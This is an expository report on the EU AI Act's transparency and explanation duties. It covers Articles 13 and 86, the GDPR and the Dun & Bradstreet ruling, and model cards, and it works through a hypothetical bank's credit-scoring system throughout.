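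This is the only case in which Article 26 expressly prohibits use because the provider has not supplied information. A city cannot use software to assess benefit claims until the provider has registered it. The private bank is not bound by this rule, but it can check the same database before it buys a credit scorer. A missing entry would suggest that the vendor has neglected its obligations or considers the system exempt.

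### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on output from a listed high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this condition depends on the person's own view of the harm, the deployer could not easily refuse an explanation because it disagreed.

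The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. In the example, the system's role is to produce a score, and a score of 0.20 or above leads to refusal unless a loan officer intervenes. The main elements are the missed payment, the short employment and anything else the officer considered.

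The right has several limits:

- It excludes safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- It covers only the Annex III list, so a patient can't use it to query a decision based on an AI medical device that is high-risk solely because of product law.
- EU or national law can restrict it, for instance to protect a police investigation.
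- It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request for an explanation and no procedure for refusing one. In its 2026 position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to give its reasons within a short, fixed period.

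The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to listed uses until December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then. The exemption for older systems also covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. Read literally, the exemption means that an applicant refused in 2030 based on the output of an unchanged system first sold in November 2027 would have no right under Article 86, though they might still have one under data protection law.

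### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

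CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court and argued that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, but she had been refused the contract because of an assessment that indicated the opposite.

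An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK challenged the city's refusal in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The second court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

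The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The agency must provide this explanation even if the system is complicated.

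The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept as sufficient a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The credit scorer might say, for example, "With a longer period in your job, you would have received the loan." CK was also entitled to an explanation of why the score she received differed from the one that counted against her.

The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

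This procedure works only if the company has the information. Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score itself, but the bank in the example may never have seen the vendor's formula, in which case it could not show it to a judge. The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to supply such information to an authority or court.

### How the two rights fit together

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
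|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based on output from a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Those based solely on automated processing |
| Who must explain | The deployer | The controller, which decides why and how to process personal data |
| What they must explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
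| Trade secrets | No specific rule in the article | An authority or court weighs the interests |

The bank would normally be both deployer and controller. Which right applies depends mainly on how much its loan officers contribute to the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A refused applicant can therefore probably use the GDPR right if the officers almost always follow the score. That right may not apply if the officers genuinely weigh other evidence, in which case Article 86 becomes more useful.

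For this reason, according to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but many banks and employers involve a person in their decisions, and Article 86 clearly covers those cases.

Lawyers disagree about how much detail Article 86 requires. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, written before the Court's ruling, treats it as the narrower right, under which the deployer must explain the system's role and the content of the decision but not the logic behind it. BEUC argues that the ruling should also guide how Article 86 is read, because both laws aim to help people enforce their rights. It believes an explanation should let consumers recognise breaches of the Act, such as ineffective human oversight or biased data.

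BEUC's argument from purpose is stronger than its argument from wording. The two provisions share the word "meaningful", but Article 86 does not mention "logic". A bank would also struggle to reveal bias in the vendor's training data without access to it. Still, an applicant would have little basis for a challenge if the explanation named the main elements but not how they affected the result.

### What the bank can tell a refused applicant

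Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has missed a payment and recently changed jobs. It has only the vendor's instructions, with the sample lines given earlier:

| The applicant's question | Can the vendor's papers answer it? | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system predict? | Yes: default within two years | Nothing |
| What counts as a missed payment? | Yes: one more than 30 days late | Nothing |
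| How often does the system wrongly refuse people? | Yes: half of the 500 people it refused in tests had repaid | Nothing |
| Could a person have overruled it? | Yes: loan officers can overrule any score | Nothing |
| What was my score, and what data did you use? | No | The log and the application file |
| Were those data correct? | No | The original payment and employment records |
| What would have changed the result? | No | Results from running the scorer with different inputs |
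| Why did nobody overrule the score? | No | The loan officer's notes |
| Why is the cut-off 0.20? | No, they give only the permitted range | The bank's lending policy |

The papers describe the system in general, while Article 86 concerns one decision. Even perfect instructions would not contain the applicant's score or the officer's reasons. The vendor might also have omitted the definition of a missed payment, which Article 13 requires only "when appropriate".

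With its own records and a few extra runs of the scorer, the bank could write:

> Our scoring system estimated a 50% chance that you would default, and we refuse loans at 20% or above. The reasons were a payment more than 30 days late and the short time you have been in your job. With only one of these, your score would have been 15% or less and we would have accepted you. A loan officer reviewed your application and found no reason to overrule the score.

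This explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and includes the kind of comparison the Court suggested. The bank didn't need the vendor's formula because it could try all four combinations of the two yes/no inputs. With hundreds of inputs, it could not try every combination and would need the vendor's help to find the changes that matter.

Even an accurate comparison can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would have been approved with $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a larger balance can only help. With a complex model, both assumptions may be wrong. The paper proposes that lenders state which changes would leave the advice valid and which could alter the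 result.

The bank's letter has the same weakness. The applicant may wait until the new job no longer counts as short employment and then apply again. By then the vendor, which updates the model every three months, may have changed it, or the bank may have lowered its cut-off to 0.15. Either change could lead to another refusal, so the bank should add to the letter that the comparison applies only to the current model and cut-off.

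## Whether the law requires explanations of individual outputs

If the bank's scoring model had 300 inputs, the bank would need the vendor's help to explain a refusal. The most direct help would be an output explanation, an account of why the system produced that particular score. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether Article 13 obliges the vendor to provide one, partly because they use the key terms differently.

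### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Article 13 uses the words "transparent", "interpret" and "explain", but the Act's list of definitions includes none of them. Recital 27 comes closest to a definition, describing transparency as appropriate traceability and explainability, combined with telling people they are dealing with an AI system and informing deployers of its capabilities and limits. A provider can't work out from this how much it has to explain and how much it can simply document.

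The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. As Schnurr summarises it in his 2025 paper, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

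Researchers often use other definitions of interpretability and explainability. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) calls a model interpretable if a reasonably skilled user can follow it from input to output without help, and a system explainable if it automatically produces an explanation of its output. A linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, is interpretable but not explainable under these definitions, because its weights would probably mean nothing to a layperson.

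| Word | AI Act | NIST | Gyevnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No definition, but Article 13 requires enough of it for deployers to interpret outputs | People who interact with the system have information about it and its outputs | The same as interpretability in a purely technical sense, which they consider too narrow for the law |
| Interpretability | No definition | Users understand why the system produced an output and what it means, given the system's purpose | The model is simple enough to follow unaided |
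| Explainability | No definition | Someone can describe the mechanisms by which the system works | The system generates explanations of its outputs |

These uses of "transparent" conflict. If a vendor publishes a thorough manual for a neural network with millions of parameters, the system becomes more transparent in NIST's sense. But a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues, which Schnurr quotes, would still not call it transparent, because the survey reserves the word for models that people can understand without such help. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency by what people without a technical background can understand, and interpretability by what experts in the subject can understand. It also notes that people often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

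NIST's definition of interpretability combines two kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the other. A loan officer may know that about 15 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.15 default, without knowing why a particular applicant scored 0.15. Schnurr similarly distinguishes broad interpretability, an understanding of how a system generally works, from narrow interpretability, an understanding of why it produced a certain output. The dispute over Article 13 is about whether providers must always make the narrow kind possible.

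### The case for a duty to explain outputs

The argument for such a duty has three steps:

1. Deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's outputs.
2. Nobody can interpret the output of an opaque model, meaning one whose workings people can't follow, without an explanation of that output.
3. The provider of an opaque model must therefore supply output explanations.

Five provisions support the view that the law requires explanations of individual outputs, although each is qualified. Four are in Article 13 of the European Commission's edition of the amended text. The fifth, Article 14(4)(c), concerns the people who oversee the system.

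| Provision | Support for the argument | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Deployers must be able to "interpret a system's output" | It requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency and names no method |
| 13(3)(b)(iv) | The instructions must cover the system's capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output" | "Where applicable" |
| 13(3)(b)(vii) | The instructions must contain information that enables deployers to interpret the output | "Where applicable" |
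| 13(3)(d) | The instructions must cover technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | It covers only measures "put in place" |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools | "As appropriate and proportionate", with the tools only as an example |

Gyevnar and colleagues found two kinds of explanation in the 2021 draft of the Act. They read Article 13 as requiring explanations before anyone runs the system, in the form of instructions for use. In their view, Article 14(4)(c) seems to require explanations after a decision, because "interpretation tools and methods" include software that explains outputs. But they argue that lawmakers see transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, not as a property of an algorithm, so a provider can't achieve it merely by adding an explanation tool.

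Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) apply a similar reading to the final Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. One of them, a legal expert, sorted the Act's provisions by who must receive an explanation, what it must cover and when. They conclude that Articles 13 and 14 together call for explanations of single outputs and of the model as a whole, before and after the system makes a decision. They add quality requirements, for example that an explanation must not leave out inputs that influenced the result and that similar cases should receive similar explanations.

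Some auditors may also come to expect explanations of outputs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a way to verify compliance, and one of its Article 13 checks is whether recognised methods are used to explain outputs understandably. A vendor that supplied only a manual would have no evidence to offer for this check.

Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a question that helps someone understand. By that definition, "about 15 in 100 applicants with the same inputs default" is an explanation. But the paper compares only algorithms that extract information from a model, such as the feature-attribution method SHAP. A provider could accept the paper's definition and still doubt that the Act requires one of these algorithms.

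### The case that documentation can be enough

By contrast, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues argue in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the draft neither requires explanation methods nor bans opaque models. They say it pursues its aims through human oversight and transparency, which includes documentation. Many of them worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the paper is not an official position.

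Schnurr extends this view to the final Act. He argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally make its outputs interpretable enough. Providers would need an explanation method, or a model simple enough to understand directly, only where nothing else could reduce a particular risk. He would leave identifying those cases to guidelines or standards for each field, such as lending or medicine.

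The wording of recital 72 gives this view some support. In the passage that Punzi and colleagues quote, the aim is for deployers to understand how a system works, judge its performance and know its strengths and weaknesses. These aims concern the system in general rather than individual outputs.

Schnurr's other reasons are practical. No method works for every system, and an explanation computed afterwards may not match what the model did. Explanations also change people's decisions, even in later cases without one, and people are more likely to follow an explanation that confirms what they already believe. A plausible but wrong explanation could therefore lead a loan officer to misjudge many applicants. Gyevnar and colleagues agree that an incorrect explanation is arguably more damaging than none.

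Schnurr's argument is weakest in its claim that general information can help people infer why a system produced a specific output. The vendor's test results show that the credit scorer wrongly refuses 12% of applicants under 25 who would repay, but a loan officer can't tell from this why one 23-year-old scored 0.50. If the scorer used two inputs, the officer could guess the reason, but if it used 300, the general information would hardly help.

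His exception is also hard to apply because the guidelines that would define it do not exist. A vendor can't yet look up whether credit scoring needs output explanations. The CERRE members that gave the paper support or input include Amazon and Microsoft, which could benefit from a lighter duty, as well as Mozilla and two national regulators. CERRE states that none of them is responsible for the paper's content.

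### Testing the argument

The three-step argument works only if "interpret" has the same meaning in steps 1 and 2. If it means knowing what an output indicates, step 1 is true but step 2 is false. Someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain can decide to take an umbrella without knowing how the forecaster's model arrived at 70%. They need only evidence that it rains on about 70% of the days given that forecast. If "interpret" means knowing why the system produced the output, step 2 is close to true, but step 1 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

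The rest of Article 13(1) helps choose between these meanings because it ties the degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, which include human oversight. The information a loan officer needs therefore depends on the decisions the officer has to make.

Article 13 seems to require explanations of individual outputs for some kinds of oversight but not for all. Suppose an applicant is refused with a score of 0.50, and the officer reviewing the case discovers that a missed payment on the record was the bank's own mistake. The officer would overrule the refusal if they knew that the missed payment had raised the score from 0.10 to 0.50, but they can't tell whether the mistake matters from just the score and a table of error rates. If the officer's only task is to send every score between 0.15 and 0.25 to a colleague for a fresh assessment, the score and the vendor's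 general guidance are probably enough.

Article 86 requires the bank to explain decisions to applicants, and the bank can't explain a decision it doesn't understand. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, outside the obligations to which Article 13(1) refers, so the bank may owe an applicant an explanation that the Act does not clearly oblige the vendor to make possible. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticises Article 86 for neglecting the split of responsibility between developers and deployers.

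Step 3 goes too far even if both earlier steps are true, because a provider could do without output explanations by choosing a simpler model, such as a short decision tree that officers can follow themselves. Schnurr expects such models to be less accurate in general, although specialised ones can do fairly well on tabular data such as loan applications. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom he cites, disputes that simpler models have to be less accurate and wants developers to stop using opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. The Act leaves the choice of model to the provider.

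### What "where applicable" excuses

Item (b)(iv) is the only part of Article 13 that contains the word "explain", and its requirement holds only "where applicable". That condition could mean that a provider must describe explanatory features if the system has any, or that the provider must supply such features wherever an explanation would be useful. The first reading fits the wording better, because the instructions must state the system's "technical capabilities and characteristics", and a provider can only state those that exist. On this reading, a provider whose system has no explanatory features has no obligation under (b)(iv).

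Providers have less room to rely on the condition in (b)(vii). Nearly every output needs some interpretation, so a provider that left this item out would have to show that deployers could not misread a bare result. Item (d) has no condition, but it requires providers to describe only the technical measures they have put in place. Article 14 determines whether they have to build any.

The list in Article 13(3) sets only the minimum content of the instructions, so it doesn't limit Article 13(1). A vendor whose system has no explanation capabilities to describe can satisfy Article 13(3)(b)(iv) and still breach Article 13(1) if loan officers can't use the system's scores properly.

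### From the 2021 draft to the final text

Both Gyevnar and Panigutti, with their colleagues, based their analyses on the 2021 draft. Several later changes affect their arguments:

- **New items in the instructions.** The draft contained neither (b)(iv) nor (b)(vii), so Article 13 now refers to explaining outputs where it previously did not.
- **Less demanding oversight.** The draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which Gyevnar and colleagues considered impossible for opaque models. The final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones.
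- **A weaker reference to tools.** Under the draft, overseers had to take interpretation tools into account "in particular". The final text mentions the tools only "for example".
- **A rejected definition.** In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to define transparency as the use of all available technical means, given the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable. It also wanted deployers to understand systems well enough to explain decisions to the people affected. Lawmakers left both out of Article 13.

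The rejected definition is the best historical evidence against a general duty to explain outputs, because lawmakers had a clear version of that duty before them and did not adopt it. The two new items show that lawmakers still wanted deployers to learn about any explanatory features a provider offers. Panigutti and colleagues' conclusion is therefore more consistent with the changes than the view that Article 14 requires explanations after every decision.

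No official position settles the question. Neither the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which concern Article 50, nor its draft guidelines on high-risk classification address it. Global Data Review's *End user transparency not the key objective of AI Act* reports that, while the Act was still in preparation, a Commission official said it would regulate only the relationship between developers and their customers because data protection law already dealt with transparency towards individuals. The official's statement leaves open what developers must tell their customers, and lawmakers later gave individuals a right under Article 86 anyway. Courts will have few chances to interpret Article 13 before its duties begin to apply in December 2027.

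### Three test cases

The two readings lead to different results for some systems but not for others:

| System | If Article 13 always requires output explanations | If documentation can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque credit model with excellent performance tables | Fails | Passes, unless overseers need reasons for individual scores |
| Simple points-based score with no manual | Fails, although anyone can follow the calculation | Fails |
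| Image classifier with heat maps | Passes only if the heat maps are accurate and the instructions are complete | Passes only if the instructions are complete and describe the heat maps correctly |

Suppose the vendor replaces its credit scorer with a neural network that uses 300 inputs. The vendor's tables give error rates for every age group and cut-off, and they show that 34 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.34 default. A loan officer knows what the score means but not which of the 300 inputs to check for mistakes. If the bank expects officers to catch such mistakes, the tables are not enough under either reading.

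The vendor could help by showing how uncertain the score is, even without explaining it. Schnurr suggests that stating a system's uncertainty about an output may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than an explanation. If the screen showed a likely range of 0.15 to 0.60 next to the score of 0.34, the officer would know to look for more evidence but wouldn't know where to look.

Suppose a bank uses a scorecard whose points were learned by software from past loans. (If people had chosen the points by hand, the scorecard might not count as an AI system.) It gives 10 points for a missed payment and 5 for short employment, and the bank refuses anyone with 15. Any loan officer can see why an applicant has 15 points. But without instructions for use, the officer doesn't know whether 15 points means a 20% or an 80% chance of default, or how late a payment must be to count as missed. The scorecard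 is interpretable in Gyevnar's sense, but the vendor breaches Article 13 by not supplying those instructions.

Panigutti and colleagues illustrate their argument with AI-based proctoring, the monitoring of students during exams. Suppose a university buys a system that flags possible cheating in webcam images, a use that the Act lists as high-risk. For each flagged image, the system produces a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the result. One map shows a red patch over a student's hand. The invigilator can see where to look, but not whether the model detected a phone or an unusual movement. The map also doesn't show how often the system flags honest students, or whether it does so more often for students with a disability that affects how they move.

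The provider must describe the heat maps in the instructions under items (b)(iv) and (d), but it must also give the university the error rates and everything else on the list. Poor maps could even count against the provider. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that providers breach Article 13(1) if they rely on rankings of inputs that change whenever they retrain the model. Gyevnar and colleagues recommend that assessors treat an explanation tool and the system it explains as one unit, so a provider could not dismiss a misleading heat map as an optional extra. At a minimum, the instructions should warn invigilators that a red patch marks what influenced the model and is not evidence of cheating.

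## What model cards contain and which duties they cover

A provider that has to write instructions for use may already have a model card. To meet Article 13, the credit-scoring vendor would have to send the bank more than its card. Even a careful card would cover only three of the article's twelve items fully and four partly. It would contain nothing on the other five, which include human oversight.

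### The original proposal

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model they release. They were responding to errors that were discovered only after companies had put models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others then showed that such systems made more errors with darker-skinned women.

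The proposal lists seven kinds of reader, including other developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its outputs, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The list includes the bank's managers but not its loan officers, who would work with the scores every day.

Mitchell and colleagues most emphasize test results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. They illustrate the need for combinations with a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

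A credit scorer can hide the same problem. Suppose the vendor's test data also record each borrower's sex. The table shows how many of the people who repaid would have been wrongly refused at the 0.20 cut-off:

| | Under 25 | 25 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 75 of 415 (18%) | 50 of 4,095 (1%) | 125 of 4,510 (2.8%) |
| Men | 25 of 415 (6%) | 100 of 4,100 (2%) | 125 of 4,515 (2.8%) |
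| Everyone | 100 of 830 (12%) | 150 of 8,195 (2%) | 250 of 9,025 (2.8%) |

The rates for men and women are the same. A card that gave results by age and by sex, but not by both together, would not show that the system wrongly refuses 18% of young women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, includes two sample cards. One is for a model that detects smiles in photographs, and it shows that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than it did people in other groups. The other is for a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version of that model did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want a new card with each release. The toxicity card also warns against fully automated moderation, but it doesn't explain how human moderators should check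 the scores.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubt that anyone can soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommend using them alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

### A card for the credit-scoring model

The template has nine parts. If the vendor filled it in carefully, its card might look like this:

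| Part | What the template asks for | The vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | "Version 1.0, January 2028, by Example Scoring Ltd, 1 Main Street, Dublin. Machine-learning model with two yes/no inputs: missed payment and short employment." |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | "For banks. Estimates the probability that a person applying for a consumer loan of up to €20,000 will default within two years. Not for mortgages or for setting interest rates." |
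| Factors | Groups and conditions that could affect performance | "Age, sex and the state of the economy. Ethnic origin may also matter, but our data do not record it." |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-offs and the reasons for choosing them | "Share of defaulters refused and share of good customers refused, at a cut-off of 0.20." |
| Evaluation data | Test data, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | "10,000 past consumer loans with known outcomes." |
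| Training data | The same details, where possible | "Past consumer loans from three lenders, whose names are confidential. About 9% of the borrowers were under 25." |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | "Refused 250 of 975 defaulters and 250 of 9,025 people who repaid. The table gives results by age and sex." |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | "Wrongful refusals fall most heavily on women under 25." |
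| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | "We have not tested the model in a recession." |

The entry on training data gives little detail, which the template permits. Mitchell and colleagues expected that some developers would have to keep this data confidential, and asked them to give at least basic facts about the groups of people in it. They also describe the nine parts as a starting point that developers can adapt.

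### The card compared with Article 13

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 13 as amended in July 2026. Measured against its list, the vendor's card does as follows:

| Item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Provider's name and contact details | Covered | The vendor built the model itself. A provider that bought its model would have to add its own details. |
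| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Covered | The entry specifies the borrowers, the type and size of loan and the period. |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Partly covered | The card gives error rates and mentions recessions, but has nothing on cybersecurity. |
| (b)(iii) Risks from use and foreseeable misuse | Partly covered | It names uses to avoid and one group at risk, but not the circumstances in which harm could occur. |
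| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain outputs | Absent | The display of each input's contribution is part of the system's screen, not the model. |
| (b)(v) Performance for particular groups | Covered | It gives results by age, by sex and by both together. |
| (b)(vi) Input data or data sets | Partly covered | It describes the data sets and names the inputs, but does not define a missed payment. |
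| (b)(vii) Guidance on interpreting outputs | Partly covered | It explains what the score predicts, but not how an officer should treat a score of 0.15. |
| (c) Planned changes | Absent | It describes one version and one cut-off. |
| (d) Human oversight | Absent | The template has no section for it. |
| (e) Computing resources, lifetime and maintenance | Absent | The template has no section for them. |
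| (f) Logs | Absent | The model produces scores, and other software records them. |

Items (d) and (e) apply to every high-risk system, so a vendor that supplied only this card would breach Article 13 regardless of how an authority interpreted "where applicable" and "when appropriate".

Some of the other results are debatable. The card covers the intended purpose only because the vendor chose to be specific. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, so the vendor could also have completed the section with "supports lending decisions". In *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022), Hupont and Gómez object that model cards ask about intended use only in very broad terms, and that the sample entries are not detailed enough for complex legal questions.

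For item (b)(vi), the vendor could use the "or" in the wording to claim full coverage, because the card describes its data sets.

A developer could also add information about explanations, since Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability methods as optional. This would satisfy item (b)(iv) only if it described what the bank's system can show a loan officer. A note that the vendor's engineers had used such a method during development would not help the officer.

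### A model is only part of a system

Most of these gaps arise because a model card describes a trained model, while the Act regulates the whole system, which also includes a decision cut-off, a user interface, other software and arrangements for the people who use it.

Two banks that buy the same credit-scoring model would receive the same model card, even if they use the model differently. One bank might refuse applicants who score 0.20 or higher and have an officer check every refusal. The other might automatically refuse applicants who score 0.15 or higher, which would wrongly refuse far more people.

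The template partly allows for this, because it covers which cut-offs the developer used and why. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that digital cards include a slider, so readers can see the results at different cut-offs. But a slider would not show the bank which settings the vendor had assessed for compliance, and the template has no place for the officer's check.

The screen that displays the scores can also lead to wrong decisions. If it rounded to one decimal place, a score of 0.15, which is low enough for a loan, could appear as 0.2, the level at which the bank refuses applicants. An officer might then refuse the loan by mistake, even though the model had worked correctly and its card was accurate.

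Other components can also change the error rate. Suppose, as before, that a language model reads the bank statements, and it wrongly reports a missed payment for 2% of applicants who have never missed one. The test data include 2,000 people with short employment and no missed payment. The language model's mistakes would raise the scores of 40 of them from 0.10 to 0.50, so the system would refuse them. About 36 of the 40 would have repaid, so the number of wrongful refusals would rise from 250 to 286.

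Neither model's card would show how many loans the bank refuses because the language model misreads statements. The credit-scoring model's card is based on correct inputs, and a card for the language model would give only its rate of misreadings. To count the refusals, the vendor has to test the two models together.

### Comparisons with the draft Act

Before the Act became law, Pistilli and colleagues predicted in *Stronger Together* (2023) that companies would use model cards to comply with Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV. They did not compare the model card with each requirement.

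*Documenting high-risk AI* (Hupont, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) assessed more systematically how well existing documentation methods met the draft Act's requirements on technical documentation and information for users. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) reports that this study identified 20 pieces of information needed to document AI systems and their data, and checked six widely used methods for them.

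IBM's AI FactSheets covered the most overall. Model cards and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) framework for classifying AI systems came next. The other three methods focus on data, which they covered well, but they lacked technical information about AI systems. FactSheets describe a whole AI system rather than just its model, so their broader coverage is consistent with the explanation that model cards are too narrow.

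This ranking doesn't show how close any method comes to compliance. The total of 20 depends on how finely the researchers divided the requirements. In a separate analysis, Golpayegani and colleagues found 50 pieces of information in Annex IV alone. They consider both analyses incomplete because neither fully covers the documentation of risk management.

Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023) surveyed many more methods in *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*. They started from six influential papers, including the one that introduced model cards, and collected the works these papers cited and those that had cited them by October 2022. At least two researchers checked each of the resulting 2,237 papers, and the team identified 36 distinct methods.

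Half of these methods cover only data, 14 cover both data and models, and 4 cover only models. Few cover a complete system, including the other software and hardware that affect its results. The intended readers are also mostly technical:

| Intended reader | Methods, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 32 |
| Auditors | 15 |
| People who use the finished system | 13 |
| Authorities and regulators | 12 |
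| People whose data the system uses or whom it affects | 6 |

Most of the methods were therefore not written for readers such as loan officers. Micheli and colleagues also found none that focused explicitly on legal compliance, which they attributed to the regulation being new. They still considered existing methods well suited to informing users of AI systems, and thought these methods could develop into technical standards.

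Both studies compared documentation with the draft Act, which did not yet contain items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii). Micheli and colleagues could also have missed methods developed outside this research literature, such as the manuals of companies that already sell regulated products.

### Instructions built on a model card

Schnurr considered the final text in his 2025 paper and proposed that providers use model cards as a basis for the instructions. He thinks a complete card can cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, the technical capabilities relevant to explaining outputs, and the data. It can also provide some of the guidance on interpreting outputs. Providers would then have to add:

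- how the model fits into the wider system, and how other data processing affects the output;
- risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- circumstances that could reduce accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity;
- performance for particular groups of people;
- with each new release, what has changed since the last major version.

Schnurr suggests that providers take the information on risks, circumstances and groups from their technical documentation and illustrate it with examples. The technical documentation must cover this information in more detail. Schnurr calls a card that also describes the wider system a "system card".

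He is describing what cards usually concentrate on in practice, so he lists performance for particular groups as an addition, even though Mitchell and colleagues made it the core of their proposal. Surveys of published cards support his description. He gives cards more credit for explanatory features than the comparison above does, although the original template has no section for them.

His proposal would improve the vendor's card considerably, because the bank would learn about the 36 extra wrongful refusals and the language model that reads statements. But a list of past changes does not meet item (c), which concerns planned changes. Schnurr also discusses human oversight mainly in terms of interpreting outputs, and his categories of information have no obvious place for maintenance or logs. The vendor would have to write those parts of the instructions from scratch.

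### What published cards contain

Most of the evidence on published cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data sets. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from the site. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a research review, they found that fewer than half of the models had a card, and that developers rarely filled in sections such as limitations and environmental impact. Liang and colleagues also found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers have some incentive to write them. Their figures describe the site before the Act became law.

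In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with ethics guidelines. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. They chose five of the ten cards at random from those the earlier studies had praised, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

All ten cards had information about the quality of the data, training or test results. Six assessed the risks of using the model. None described the factors that influence the model's accuracy, although the original template has a section for them, and none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Overall, the cards concentrated on capabilities and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and the user's autonomy. The sample is small, but other researchers had recommended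 five of the ten cards, so typical cards are probably worse.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether they covered 11 topics. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Share of cards that mention it |
|---|---|
| Model architecture, evaluation metrics, computing requirements | Over 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
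| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses to avoid | About 60% |
| Interpretability | About 20% |

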